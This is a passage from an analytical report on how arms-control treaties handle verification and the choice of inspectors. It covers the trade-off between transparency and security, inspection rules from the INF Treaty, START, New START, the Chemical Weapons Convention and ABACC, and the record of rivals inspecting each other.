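By the same logic, if everyone knew that Sudland always claimed two launchers too many, a report of twelve would mean ten. But the decision after an inspection is often a choice between two actions, such as imposing sanctions or not. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari 2021) shows that this correction then fails. The parties sometimes tell the truth and sometimes misreport, so when their reports conflict, the decision-maker knows that at least one is false but can't always tell which. Some decisions will be wrong, even though both parties in the model know the truth.

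Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, find that adding a second source with the opposite bias makes the decision-maker better off if that source loses enough by lying. Such a source still restrains the first but adds few distortions of its own. The result does not always hold, because a sufficiently sceptical decision-maker can learn almost everything from a single source.

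For reciprocal inspection, this suggests making it harder for the rival to lie without being caught. A treaty could require both sides to sign each measurement on the spot, or to keep a sealed half of every sample so that a laboratory elsewhere can repeat the test. Norland could then expose an invented finding. These rules do much less to stop either side from withholding evidence. Sudland may keep back the satellite picture that would explain its suspicion, and Norland may keep a door locked. Milgrom and Roberts's sceptic would infer from the locked door that Norland is cheating, but an innocent host may also have good reason to lock it.

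### Transparency against security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a theory on an innocent host's reason for refusing inspection. In its model, one state might arm secretly and another watches it. Both should want a treaty, because it would spare them an arms race or a war. But monitoring must reveal enough to make secret arming likely to fail (the transparency requirement), yet not so much that the watching state would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the other (the security requirement).

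If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always agree on how much to allow, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors also see things that would help an attacker. When a little more transparency makes the inspected state much less secure, the least monitoring that satisfies one state is more than the other can safely accept. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, and gets similar results.

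In the Norland example, Sudland's officers need to visit 42 bases a year to deter cheating. Suppose Norland's generals judge that if those officers see more than 30 bases freely, Sudland could plan a successful first strike. Then no agreement is possible. If Norland covers its equipment and closes some rooms, each visit detects less, so Sudland's officers need to visit 67 bases. But each visit also reveals less, and the generals can tolerate 70, so a treaty becomes possible. Restrictions on access made the rival's inspection look worse in the earlier calculation, but here the two sides couldn't agree to inspection without them.

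Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Nearly all the obstruction was at places connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety, such as his palaces and the offices of the security service that both hid weapons work and guarded him. He had reason to fear inspections, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA penetrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. In recordings of his meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials, reasoning as Milgrom and Roberts's sceptic would, wrongly took his refusals as a sign of guilt.

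Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on soldiers and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain resisted inspection partly because inspectors would have seen how little it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Honest hosts may therefore want to hide weakness as well as strength.

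During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964. Similar talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos without entering the country. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, it asked for access to one production plant, with a sensor that kept the design of permitted missiles secret, and the two sides agreed.

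The evidence on motives is good, because much of it comes from what officials said in private. The evidence on how often the trade-off decides the outcome is weaker. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and their figure of almost 40 per cent is these arms races' share of the world's arming over two centuries, not the share that the trade-off caused. In the case of the missile treaty, Soviet leaders dropped their objections partly because they concluded that their generals had been using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. This gives some support to earlier scholars who blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home have so much influence only because inspection intrusive enough to satisfy them is usually unsafe for the other side.

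Debs and Monteiro, two political scientists whom Coe and Vaynman cite, argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman answer that American-led investigators established this after the invasion at modest cost. This shows that the facts could be found, but those investigators had an occupying army behind them, which no treaty inspector has. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that proving compliance without helping spies is a problem, but argues that questions about why adversaries negotiate at all come first.

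The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies the theory to AI, draws on work by Vaynman and Volpe. They argue that inspectors must see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and that inspectors learn more secrets when the technology is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces.

The trade-off also depends on who inspects. It is worst with a rival's officers, who are best able to exploit what they see. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would have full access and report only whether the host was complying. In principle this would remove the trade-off, but they add that the watching state would have to trust the third party to report cheating, and the host would have to trust it to keep the rival's spies out. The international inspectorate in Iraq did not keep American intelligence officers out.

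## What treaties say about who may inspect

Negotiators deal with the conflict between transparency and security partly through rules on who appoints the inspectors, which nationalities may serve, and when the host can turn someone away. A host that can reject anyone can reject the best inspectors. Suppose Norland could reject Sudland's launcher specialists, and this cut the detection rate of Sudland's officers from 80 to 60 per cent. The officers would then, by the earlier calculation, have to visit 56 bases a year instead of 42.

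| Agreement | Who appoints the inspectors | Whose nationals they are | When the host may refuse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Each qualifying member state | The appointing state's | Never |
| INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987), short visits | The opposing party | The opposing party's | After a crime on its territory, an expulsion or a breach of the inspection rules |
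| INF Treaty, resident teams at factory gates | The opposing party | The opposing party's | For any reason within 20 days of seeing the list; later, on the same grounds as for short visits |
| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons (2010) | The opposing party | The opposing party's | After a criminal charge or conviction, an expulsion or a breach of the rules |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | The state making the flight | Usually that state's | For any reason within 30 days of seeing the list |
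| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | The head of the organisation's staff | Any member's, but in a challenge inspection neither the accuser's nor the host's | For any reason, but not once an inspection has been announced |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | The head of the organisation's staff, from a list that members help to fill | Neither the accuser's nor the host's | For any reason, but not once an inspection has been announced |
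| Safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The head of the agency's staff | Any member's | For any reason, at any time |

### Antarctica, where nobody can refuse

Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Antarctic Treaty* in December 1959, while the test ban talks were under way. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. To check compliance, each qualifying state may appoint observers from among its own citizens. It must give the observers' names to the other qualifying states, which have no right to object.

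The observers have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of Antarctica, including stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading there. Only their own country's courts can try them for what they do on duty. Their reports go to every state that has the right to inspect. A state that joined after the original twelve has that right only while it does substantial research in Antarctica, for instance by running a station.

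The Soviet Union accepted this while resisting much more limited inspection at home. The treaty's other terms help explain why. They set aside all claims to sovereignty, so no government was opening its undisputed territory. They also banned the military activities that a host would most want to hide. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the observers could see everything and still learn little that would help an attacker.

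### Lists of rivals

The treaties that opened missile bases to inspection, by contrast, gave hosts some control over who came. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of up to 200 proposed inspectors each. Either side could reject anyone proposed for the resident teams at missile factory gates. It had to accept everyone proposed for short visits, but could have an inspector removed on the grounds listed in the table.

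The difference probably reflects how long the inspectors stayed. A visit to a base normally lasted no more than 24 hours. Resident inspectors lived beside a missile factory and could ask to travel up to 50 kilometres from it for leisure, which gave them more chances to spy. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, kept the distinction. Under the US State Department's *Inspection Protocol START Treaty*, a host could object to a visiting inspector only over a criminal charge, a conviction or an expulsion, but could reject a resident "monitor" whom it simply found unacceptable. Each change to the lists could add no more than 30 inspectors and 25 monitors, which limited how many new names the other side had to vet at once.

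New START had no resident teams. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* let the host withdraw consent to an aircrew member for any reason, but to an inspector only on stated grounds. Pilots are easier to replace than inspectors who know what a missile's front section should look like.

Such grounds keep out people whom the host has already caught in wrongdoing, but not an intelligence officer with a clean record. The host decides whether a ground applies, and no outside body can overrule it. The host's main reason not to abuse this right is that its rival can remove inspectors in return.

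The INF rules also guarded against a rival inventing findings. Someone from each side signed every measurement when it was made, a safeguard of the kind that the models of costly lying support. The host's escorts took the photographs at the inspectors' request, and each side kept a copy. But inspectors needed their own government's permission to disclose what they had learned, so that government could share the findings with other countries, as Finkelstein suggested, or keep them secret.

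### Hosts on the aircraft

The Open Skies Treaty, which NATO members and former Warsaw Pact members signed in 1992, revived Eisenhower's 1955 idea of mutual surveillance flights. The inspecting state chooses the crew, and the inspected state may put its own monitors on board to watch how the crew uses the cameras. The inspected state can also insist on supplying the aircraft, and the inspectors then fly as its passengers, much as Khrushchev had proposed for test ban inspectors.

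Observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty carry people from both the observing and the observed country, which protects each from the other. The host's monitors can check that the crew keeps to the agreed route and equipment, and the visitors can check that nobody has tampered with the film. Other members can obtain copies of the pictures, so they do not have to rely on the ones an accuser chooses to show them. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

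Reciprocal inspections can also include people from other countries without a formal change in who inspects. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, an inspector from one country could lead a team with members from several. According to the Arms Control Association, every US-led inspection included inspectors from NATO allies, and some inspectors came from countries outside NATO.

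### Keeping both sides off the team

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, bar citizens of both the accusing state and the host from serving on challenge inspection teams. For nuclear tests, this reverses the Western draft treaty of April 1961, which reserved such work for the opposing side's experts. If the United States demanded an inspection in Russia under the 1996 treaty's terms, no American could serve on the team.

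The exclusion covers only nationals of the state demanding the inspection and the state being inspected, so nationals of their allies can serve. For example, an American could serve on the team if Norway accused Russia, and a Norwegian could if the United States did. A host that wants to keep out its rival's allies has to object to those inspectors by name beforehand.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state has 30 days to reject any inspector on the list circulated by the treaty's organisation, and it need not give a reason. It can also object later, but not to someone on a team that is already on its way. This prevents a host from using objections to delay an inspection. If a state rejects so many people that too few remain, the head of the organisation's staff can take the matter to its executive council.

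A host could also accept an inspector and then delay the visa. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* therefore requires a state that has accepted the list of inspectors to issue visas within 48 hours of an application.

Both treaties let the accusing state ask to send an observer, who can be its own citizen or a third country's. The host should normally agree but may refuse, and a refusal is recorded in the inspection report. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the observer can make recommendations to the inspection team, which decides what to do with them. The host decides how much the observer sees. The observer can judge whether the inspectors looked in the right places, but does not control the search or the findings. This gives the accuser some of the direct knowledge that Finkelstein wanted from reciprocal inspection. A host with something to hide may prefer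 a recorded refusal to admitting the observer.

The IAEA's rules give host states the most say over who inspects them. States without nuclear weapons that join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty must make safeguards agreements with the agency covering all their peaceful nuclear activities, as Mayhew and colleagues explain. Under the standard text of these agreements, the agency needs the state's consent to each inspector. The state can object when the agency proposes an inspector or at any time afterwards, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency's governing board can consider what to do.

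States that accept the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of inspection rules from 1997, have three months to reject a new IAEA inspector, after which silence counts as consent. They can still withdraw that consent later, and Iran has used its right of objection against experienced inspectors. If a host removes a rival state's inspectors, the rival can retaliate, for example by closing its own bases or reactors to the host's inspectors. The IAEA has no such sites, so it depends on its board to act.

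### What negotiators usually choose

Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden have recorded the terms of 128 arms control agreements going back to 1817. In April 2026 the centre held a two-day research sprint for about 60 people to work with the data. *Who Watches?*, by one of the teams (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), covers 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015.

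The parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements. This is also the most common arrangement in agreements with more parties, where it accounts for 20 of 38 mechanisms (53 per cent). A body set up by the treaty inspects in 26 per cent of those mechanisms, and an existing outside body in 21 per cent.

Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, used the same 99 mechanisms and attribute the difference to the work of coordinating inspections. Two states inspecting each other form one pair, while 190 states would form 17,955. Leklem and Maheshwari add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral staff's findings as politically motivated. The figures are consistent with both explanations and cannot show which is right.

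Institutional bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, though they make up only 21 of the 99 inspectors. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. That is plausible, since the accusing state wants others to believe the result.

The number of parties to a treaty could explain much of the same pattern. Challenge rights appear in 9 of the 21 institutional mechanisms and only 4 of the 78 reciprocal ones, but most of those 78 are in two-party treaties. If all 13 challenge rights belonged to larger agreements, then within those agreements 9 of 18 institutional mechanisms would have them, compared with 4 of 20 reciprocal ones, which is a much smaller gap. Two rivals with a quota of short-notice visits may not need a separate challenge procedure, because either can use an ordinary visit to inspect a suspect base.

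Chennery and colleagues also find that institutional inspectors tend to get access to whole areas, while parties that inspect each other get deeper access to particular items. Under New START, for example, inspectors could read the serial number on an individual missile, but only from a spot that the host's escort chose. Under the 1996 test ban treaty, a team looking for an underground nuclear explosion could search up to 1,000 square kilometres. Rivals may well prefer narrow access because it protects everything else on the base. But the type of access may depend on what is being inspected, whoever the inspectors are, because missiles can be counted individually while a suspected test site is an area of land. Antarctica is an exception to the pattern, since rivals inspect each other there with unlimited access to the whole area.

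### What the counts leave out

The 99 mechanisms reflect fewer than 99 separate decisions. START alone provided for twelve types of inspection, and Washington and Moscow negotiated several of the most detailed treaties, so a few bargains between them may account for much of the two-party total. Researchers also count the agreements differently, with Leklem and Maheshwari finding 33 treaties and Chennery and colleagues finding 31.

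The agreements are also unusual because their members accepted verification at all. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, report that nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements have no oversight. Some negotiators may have failed to agree on an inspector and settled for a treaty without one, as the test ban negotiators did in 1963. The 99 do not reflect those negotiators' preferences.

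Another sprint team (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how demanding each agreement's verification is. Their paper, *Trust but Quantify*, combines six features into a score out of 100, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The team attributes these scores to symmetry between the two governments, which both had the motive and the means to demand strict checks from each other.

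The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17.35, slightly below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The Antarctic Treaty's single short article on inspection gives observers freer access than any missile treaty, but the scoring counts mechanisms and so favours long protocols. The scores therefore reflect how elaborate the rules are better than what an inspector can see. Two-party treaties also differ in other ways that could affect results. Leklem and Maheshwari note that all ten clauses protecting satellites and other national technical means from interference are in two-party treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment. If rivals' inspectors did well, satellites might explain part of their success.

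*Who Watches the Watchers*, an essay based on the same database, also objects that researchers can record that an inspection clause exists without recording whom it burdens. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons but exempts the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. In a table of inspector types, the treaty looks like any other with an international inspectorate.

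*Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, the centre's own account of the data, lists a public code book from 2024 and a second, larger release from June 2025. Magnus Öberg and Siri Jansson, who helped to build the database, have a forthcoming article introducing it and a forthcoming chapter on the history of verification. These sources can show how researchers classified a clause, but the clauses record only what negotiators chose, not whether it worked. The count treats a right that no one has used the same as a clause that rivals used hundreds of times. For example, by about 2004 inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had carried out more than 1,300 inspections, according to the Arms Control Association, but no government had asked for a challenge inspection.

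## The record of rivals inspecting each other

American and Soviet officers had almost no practice at inspecting each other before 1988. The 1986 Stockholm Document allowed challenge inspections of large military exercises in Europe, but its 35 signatories made only five in 1987, one of them by the United States. The INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and allowed the two rivals more than 340 inspections in its first year. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* covers these inspections up to 1991. Harahan was the historian of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Pentagon set up to run the American side, so the account is detailed but comes from one of the parties.

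### A short-notice inspection, hour by hour

In the summer of 1988 each side checked the other's declared figures at every listed base. After that, they checked bases mainly through short-notice inspections. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

American teams bound for the western Soviet Union gathered in Frankfurt and had to land in Moscow. At least 16 hours before a team landed, the United States notified the Soviet Union through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices that the governments used for treaty messages. The notice gave the arrival time and the inspectors' names but not the base they would visit. Teams bound for the eastern Soviet Union flew from Japan to Ulan-Ude in Siberia. Soviet teams bound for the United States landed in Washington or at an air base near San Francisco.

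At the airport, Soviet escorts went through the team's equipment, which included tape measures, a plumb bob, scales, a compass, torches, seals, two Polaroid cameras and a radiation detector. Under the inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, the escorts could impound anything that had no use in the inspection and keep it until the team went home.

The American team leader named the base to be inspected between 4 and 24 hours after landing. The Soviet side then had nine hours to get the team there, and within the first hour it had to stop missiles and launchers covered by the treaty from leaving the site. No inspectors were there yet to enforce this, so a commander with something to hide could have tried to move it out before they arrived, though a satellite might have detected the move or one of the base's own soldiers might have reported it.

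When the team arrived, the escorts told it how many missiles and launchers were present and gave it a diagram of their locations. The briefings could last no more than an hour. The team, which had at most ten inspectors, then had 24 hours on the base. Inspectors could be posted at the exits, and no vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile could leave until they had looked inside.

Inspectors could look inside a building or container only if it was large enough to hold the smallest missile, stage or launcher that the treaty covered. They could only measure smaller ones from outside. The host could end the inspection of a larger one by showing them from the doorway that it was empty.

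Sealed missile canisters were harder to inspect. The Soviet Union converted some bases for the banned SS-20 missile into bases for the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and an SS-25 canister was big enough to hide an SS-20. But the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each type. Later teams measured canisters from the outside, and if a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 per cent, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened whatever the reading.

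If American inspectors found a large shed that did not match its description in the treaty documents, the team leader would ask the Soviet escorts to explain the "ambiguity", as the protocol called it. If the explanation did not satisfy him, an escort took two photographs of the shed with the Americans' Polaroid, one for each side. The team leader then recorded the question and the explanation in the inspection report.

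The two sides had four hours to finish the report. The host could add comments, both leaders signed, and each kept a copy. If Washington gave the minimum notice and every later step took all the time allowed, 78 hours passed between the first message and the signatures. The leaders could agree to extend an inspection by up to eight hours, but in the first three years they never did.

Officials in Washington, not the inspectors, decided whether the shed broke the treaty. They could let the matter rest or raise it in the Special Verification Commission, a body in Geneva where the two governments discussed compliance. By then both governments had the same measurements and photographs, so they could concentrate on what these meant.

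### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The treaty also let each side keep up to 30 resident inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals whose factory had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25. They had to make sure that no SS-20 left the plant inside the slightly larger SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012). The two missiles had similar first stages and canisters and travelled in similar railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

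The American inspectors could not enter the factory. They patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter, measured railcars and trucks leaving the site, and could have eight missile canisters opened each year. Only a handful of the 30 inspectors were officers or officials. A private contractor, Hughes Technical Services, supplied up to 23, including engineers, linguists and cooks.

Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until June 1987. The plant made no similar missile that could disguise a banned one, but negotiators included it because the Soviet Union would be opening one of its own to inspection. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the site each week, and inspectors could measure any cargo large enough to be the first stage of a Pershing II.

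Opening eight canisters a year gave only modest protection. If Votkinsk had shipped 80 missiles in a year (an invented figure) and one had been an SS-20, eight random openings would have had a one in ten chance of finding it. The United States therefore relied on CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could measure the second stage of every missile leaving the plant. CargoScan was not installed until January 1990.

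In late February, Soviet officials objected to how the Americans planned to store the machine's magnetic tapes, to the operating procedures and to the X-ray safety rules. The American site commander, Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and a detailed agreement signed in December already settled these points. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate. The Soviets would not let it go through the machine, so both sides agreed to park it in a building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it for eight days.

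On the evening of 9 March the Soviet officials announced that the railcar was leaving and that more would follow without X-rays. Peterson protested that they were denying the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked them to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left that day after the inspectors had measured the railcars by hand. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, then complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and each government sent a delegation to Votkinsk. After five days of talks the two sides agreed to change the procedures, and CargoScan was running by the end of March.

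Finkelstein had argued that rivals who inspect each other would get their findings quickly and could settle doubts in private. In this case Washington knew of the refusal at once and protested without needing a vote in an international body. The two governments solved the problem themselves in about a month. But the inspectors had no power to hold the railcars, and nobody outside the dispute could rule on who was right.

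### What the INF inspections found

Two American sources disagree on how many inspections each side carried out under the INF Treaty. In a Moscow speech marking the end of inspections, reprinted in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), Steven Steiner, the American ambassador responsible for the treaty, counted 540 by the United States and 311 by the Soviet Union and its successor states. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), issued five days earlier, lists 851 by the United States and 540 by the other side. Since 540 and 311 add up to 851, the fact sheet probably gives the combined total as the American share by mistake.

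Other records support Steiner's figure of 311. Soviet teams made 31 baseline inspections and another 31 inspections of bases that the United States had closed. The passage of Harahan's history republished by FAS lists 64 American escort teams for the destruction of missiles, which suggests 64 Soviet visits. Adding the full quota of 185 short-notice inspections brings the total to 311.

By the end of May 1991, inspectors had watched both countries destroy all the missiles they had declared, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. In January 1989 Roland Lajoie, the first head of the American agency, told a Latvian newspaper that about 150 inspections had shown the treaty "being fulfilled irreproachably". He was speaking as a guest in the Soviet Union and before the CargoScan dispute, which the US disarmament agency listed in its February 1991 report to Congress on Soviet violations.

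Inspectors played no part in uncovering a more serious problem. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria disclosed that they had SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned. The Soviet Union had supplied them and had not mentioned them in the negotiations. INF inspectors could visit only the sites on the agreed lists, and these missiles were at other bases, held by other governments, so the inspectors had no right to look there, however keen they were.

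The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, although the ban had no end date. According to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*, the United States planned to keep checking compliance with satellites and other information. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and neither country could send inspectors to settle the question. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

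### Counting warheads under START and New START

START, in force from 1994 to 2009, applied the INF methods to long-range weapons. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under the new treaty, while the Soviet post at Magna had no START role. Each side could make 15 inspections a year to check updated figures or visit suspect sites, with no more than two at any one place, according to an analysis of the inspection protocol published by FAS. Inspectors checked the number of warheads on missiles in separate visits. Over the treaty's life, American teams made more than 600 inspections and teams from Russia and the other successor states made more than 400.

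START counted each missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors checked that no missile carried more. New START, which took effect in February 2011, counted the warheads actually on each missile. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at places such as storage and repair sites.

At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host's crew exposed its front section, with covers over the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the host said that one of the objects was not a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. The inspectors learned very little about how the warheads worked.

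Inspectors checked only one missile per visit, but their chance of finding a violation grew with repeated visits. Suppose a country had put extra warheads on 10 per cent of its missiles, and its rival spent all ten visits a year at missile bases, choosing missiles effectively at random. The chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 65 per cent after one year and 96 per cent after three. The inspected country would also have had to give a false figure for every overloaded missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose.

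The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START. Each side was allowed 18 a year, which comes to 324 in total over the nine years to February 2020, so they used practically their whole quota for as long as inspections lasted. In those years the United States did not accuse Russia of exceeding the treaty's limits. Russia did complain that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Russian inspectors had seen the equipment, but the two countries disagreed about whether the changes could be reversed.

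### How either side could stop inspections

In March 2020 the two governments suspended New START inspections because of the Covid pandemic. In August 2022, six months after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia told the United States that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspectors. It argued that Western restrictions on flights and visas kept its inspectors out of the United States while American inspectors could still reach Russia. The United States denied this and said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors.

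President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its part in New START but would keep to its limits on weapons. The United States responded by withholding its own data and, in June, by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Mint, *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites as fears grow*). Neither country had inspected the other for almost six of the treaty's fifteen years.

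The halt made it harder to know whether Russia was keeping its promise, because satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. In early 2023 American officials judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of 2022 and might have exceeded it slightly at times. They were confident that it had not gone far above the limit.

The prospect of losing access to American bases did not stop Russia. Such a threat is weak if a government cares more about protecting its own secrets than about learning the other side's, or can learn what it wants in other ways. Russia may have been in that position, because the United States publishes a great deal about its nuclear forces in budgets and congressional hearings. American retaliation did not restore access to Russian bases, and it left both countries knowing less.

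Under New START, other countries heard the United States and Russia blame each other. An international inspectorate could not have forced its way into Russian bases any more than American inspectors could, but it could have reported Russia's refusal to other countries as a neutral witness. It could also have kept visiting American bases if the United States had agreed.

### Spying

Both countries had sensitive missile work to protect. Votkinsk assembled some of the Soviet Union's newest missiles. The Hercules complex at Magna also made rocket motors for the American MX, Trident and Midgetman missiles, on production lines that the INF Treaty did not cover.

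The United States gave its inspection agency a deputy director for counterintelligence, chosen by the head of the FBI. Hercules employees at Magna received security training before the Soviet inspectors came. When the inspectors' office arrived from the Soviet Union in four prefabricated sections, American officials examined it at the airport. The inspectors gave talks to Utah clubs and went to sports events, always with escorts, but American officials did not let them visit private homes.

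The Soviet precautions were similar. Soviet navigators joined the American crews who flew cargo towards Votkinsk. The American inspectors there lived in a compound of about 2.5 acres. Phyllis Sanders, the team's nurse, wrote in 1992 that they had to ask permission a full day before leaving, that it was often refused, and that an escort came with them when they did go out.

No government seems to have disclosed a proven case of an INF, START or New START inspector stealing secrets. This is only weak evidence that it never happened. An intelligence service that caught an inspector might prefer to watch him or have him removed quietly, and a service whose inspector succeeded would have no reason to announce it.

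What inspectors learned legally is easier to document. Lajoie said in 1988 that the inspections had given the United States "more knowledge about Soviet forces". Americans on short-notice INF visits also entered working SS-25 bases, because the Soviet Union had converted them from SS-20 bases. The INF Treaty did not limit the SS-25, but inspectors could look around any space there that might hold a banned missile. Harahan remarks that such sites might be of special interest to the inspectors. The Soviet Union had accepted this access in the treaty, and it could gather the same kind of information at American bases.

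The best-documented case of spying through inspections is the CIA's use of UN teams in Iraq, whose inspectors were supposed to be working for the UN. INF inspectors, by contrast, arrived openly as the other side's officers, and their hosts treated them as such. This gives some support to Finkelstein's view that it is safer to admit whom an inspector represents, although Iraq differed from the Soviet Union in too many other ways for a fair test.

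### Argentina and Brazil

In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals with advanced nuclear programmes, agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify this. Although ABACC is a joint body, inspectors from each country visit the other's sites.

ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes how Argentina and Brazil share control of the agency. Each country names two of the four members of the governing commission and supplies six of the twelve professional staff. An Argentine and a Brazilian swap the posts of head and deputy head each year. The governments nominate inspectors, the commission appoints them, and the staff call them in for particular missions. Between missions, the inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry.

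At the end of 2024 ABACC had 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors available, and it had used just over half of them during the year. They carried out 112 inspections and made another 61 visits to check that plants matched their declared designs. They took 49 samples of nuclear material and applied 1,265 seals. The staff concluded that both countries had kept the agreement. The agency reports 119 inspections at 75 facilities in 2025.

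ABACC does not try to inspect each country equally. In 2024 Argentine inspectors spent 387 working days at Brazilian sites, while Brazilian inspectors spent 156 at Argentine sites, although Argentina has twice as many facilities. Much of the difference came from the Angra 2 power station in Brazil, where used fuel was being moved from April to September and inspectors had to be present almost continuously. Fifteen of the year's 17 unannounced inspections were also in Brazil. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, Soviet inspectors monitored a factory in Utah from outside for 13 years largely because American inspectors were doing the same at a factory in the Urals.

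Outsiders may wonder whether Argentina and Brazil go easy on each other. An Argentine engineer who reports a discrepancy at a Brazilian plant knows that Brazilian engineers will soon inspect Argentine plants, perhaps including his own. Both governments also want to protect their nuclear industries and their good relations. If each left the other's lapses unreported, ABACC's reports would be as clean as they are now.

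Its defenders can answer that each country would be the first to suffer if the other built a bomb, so neither has much reason to help the other hide one. The agency also argues that people who work in nuclear plants make more effective inspectors, presumably because they know what a normal plant looks like. Marzo (2025) calls the system of mutual inspections "robust and independent", but he heads ABACC and so has an interest in defending it.

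The stronger reply is that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects the same facilities, under a four-way agreement in force since 1994. The two agencies carry out joint inspections, including unannounced ones, so an Argentine inspector who wanted to overlook something in Brazil would often have an IAEA inspector beside him.

This second check is only partly independent of the first. The two agencies share cameras, seals and measuring equipment to avoid duplicating work, and ABACC's inspectors coordinate the joint visits. If a shared camera failed, both agencies could miss the same event. Still, anyone diverting nuclear material would have to hide it from the international staff as well as from a friendly neighbour.

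ABACC is good evidence that mutual inspection can last, because it has continued for more than three decades, through many changes of government in Argentina and Brazil. It is weaker evidence of how inspectors behave when their countries are enemies, because the two countries had begun to settle their nuclear rivalry before they created it.

### American and Chinese visits to nuclear sites

The United States and China have never inspected each other's nuclear weapons sites under a treaty. On 6 October 2026 CNN reported that their officials had been discussing reciprocal visits to such sites. According to the CNN story carried by Scripps News, the talks were informal and preliminary, and had mostly taken place on the sidelines of meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. They covered visits to the US Department of Energy's national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents,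 and the United States was also willing to discuss nuclear test sites.

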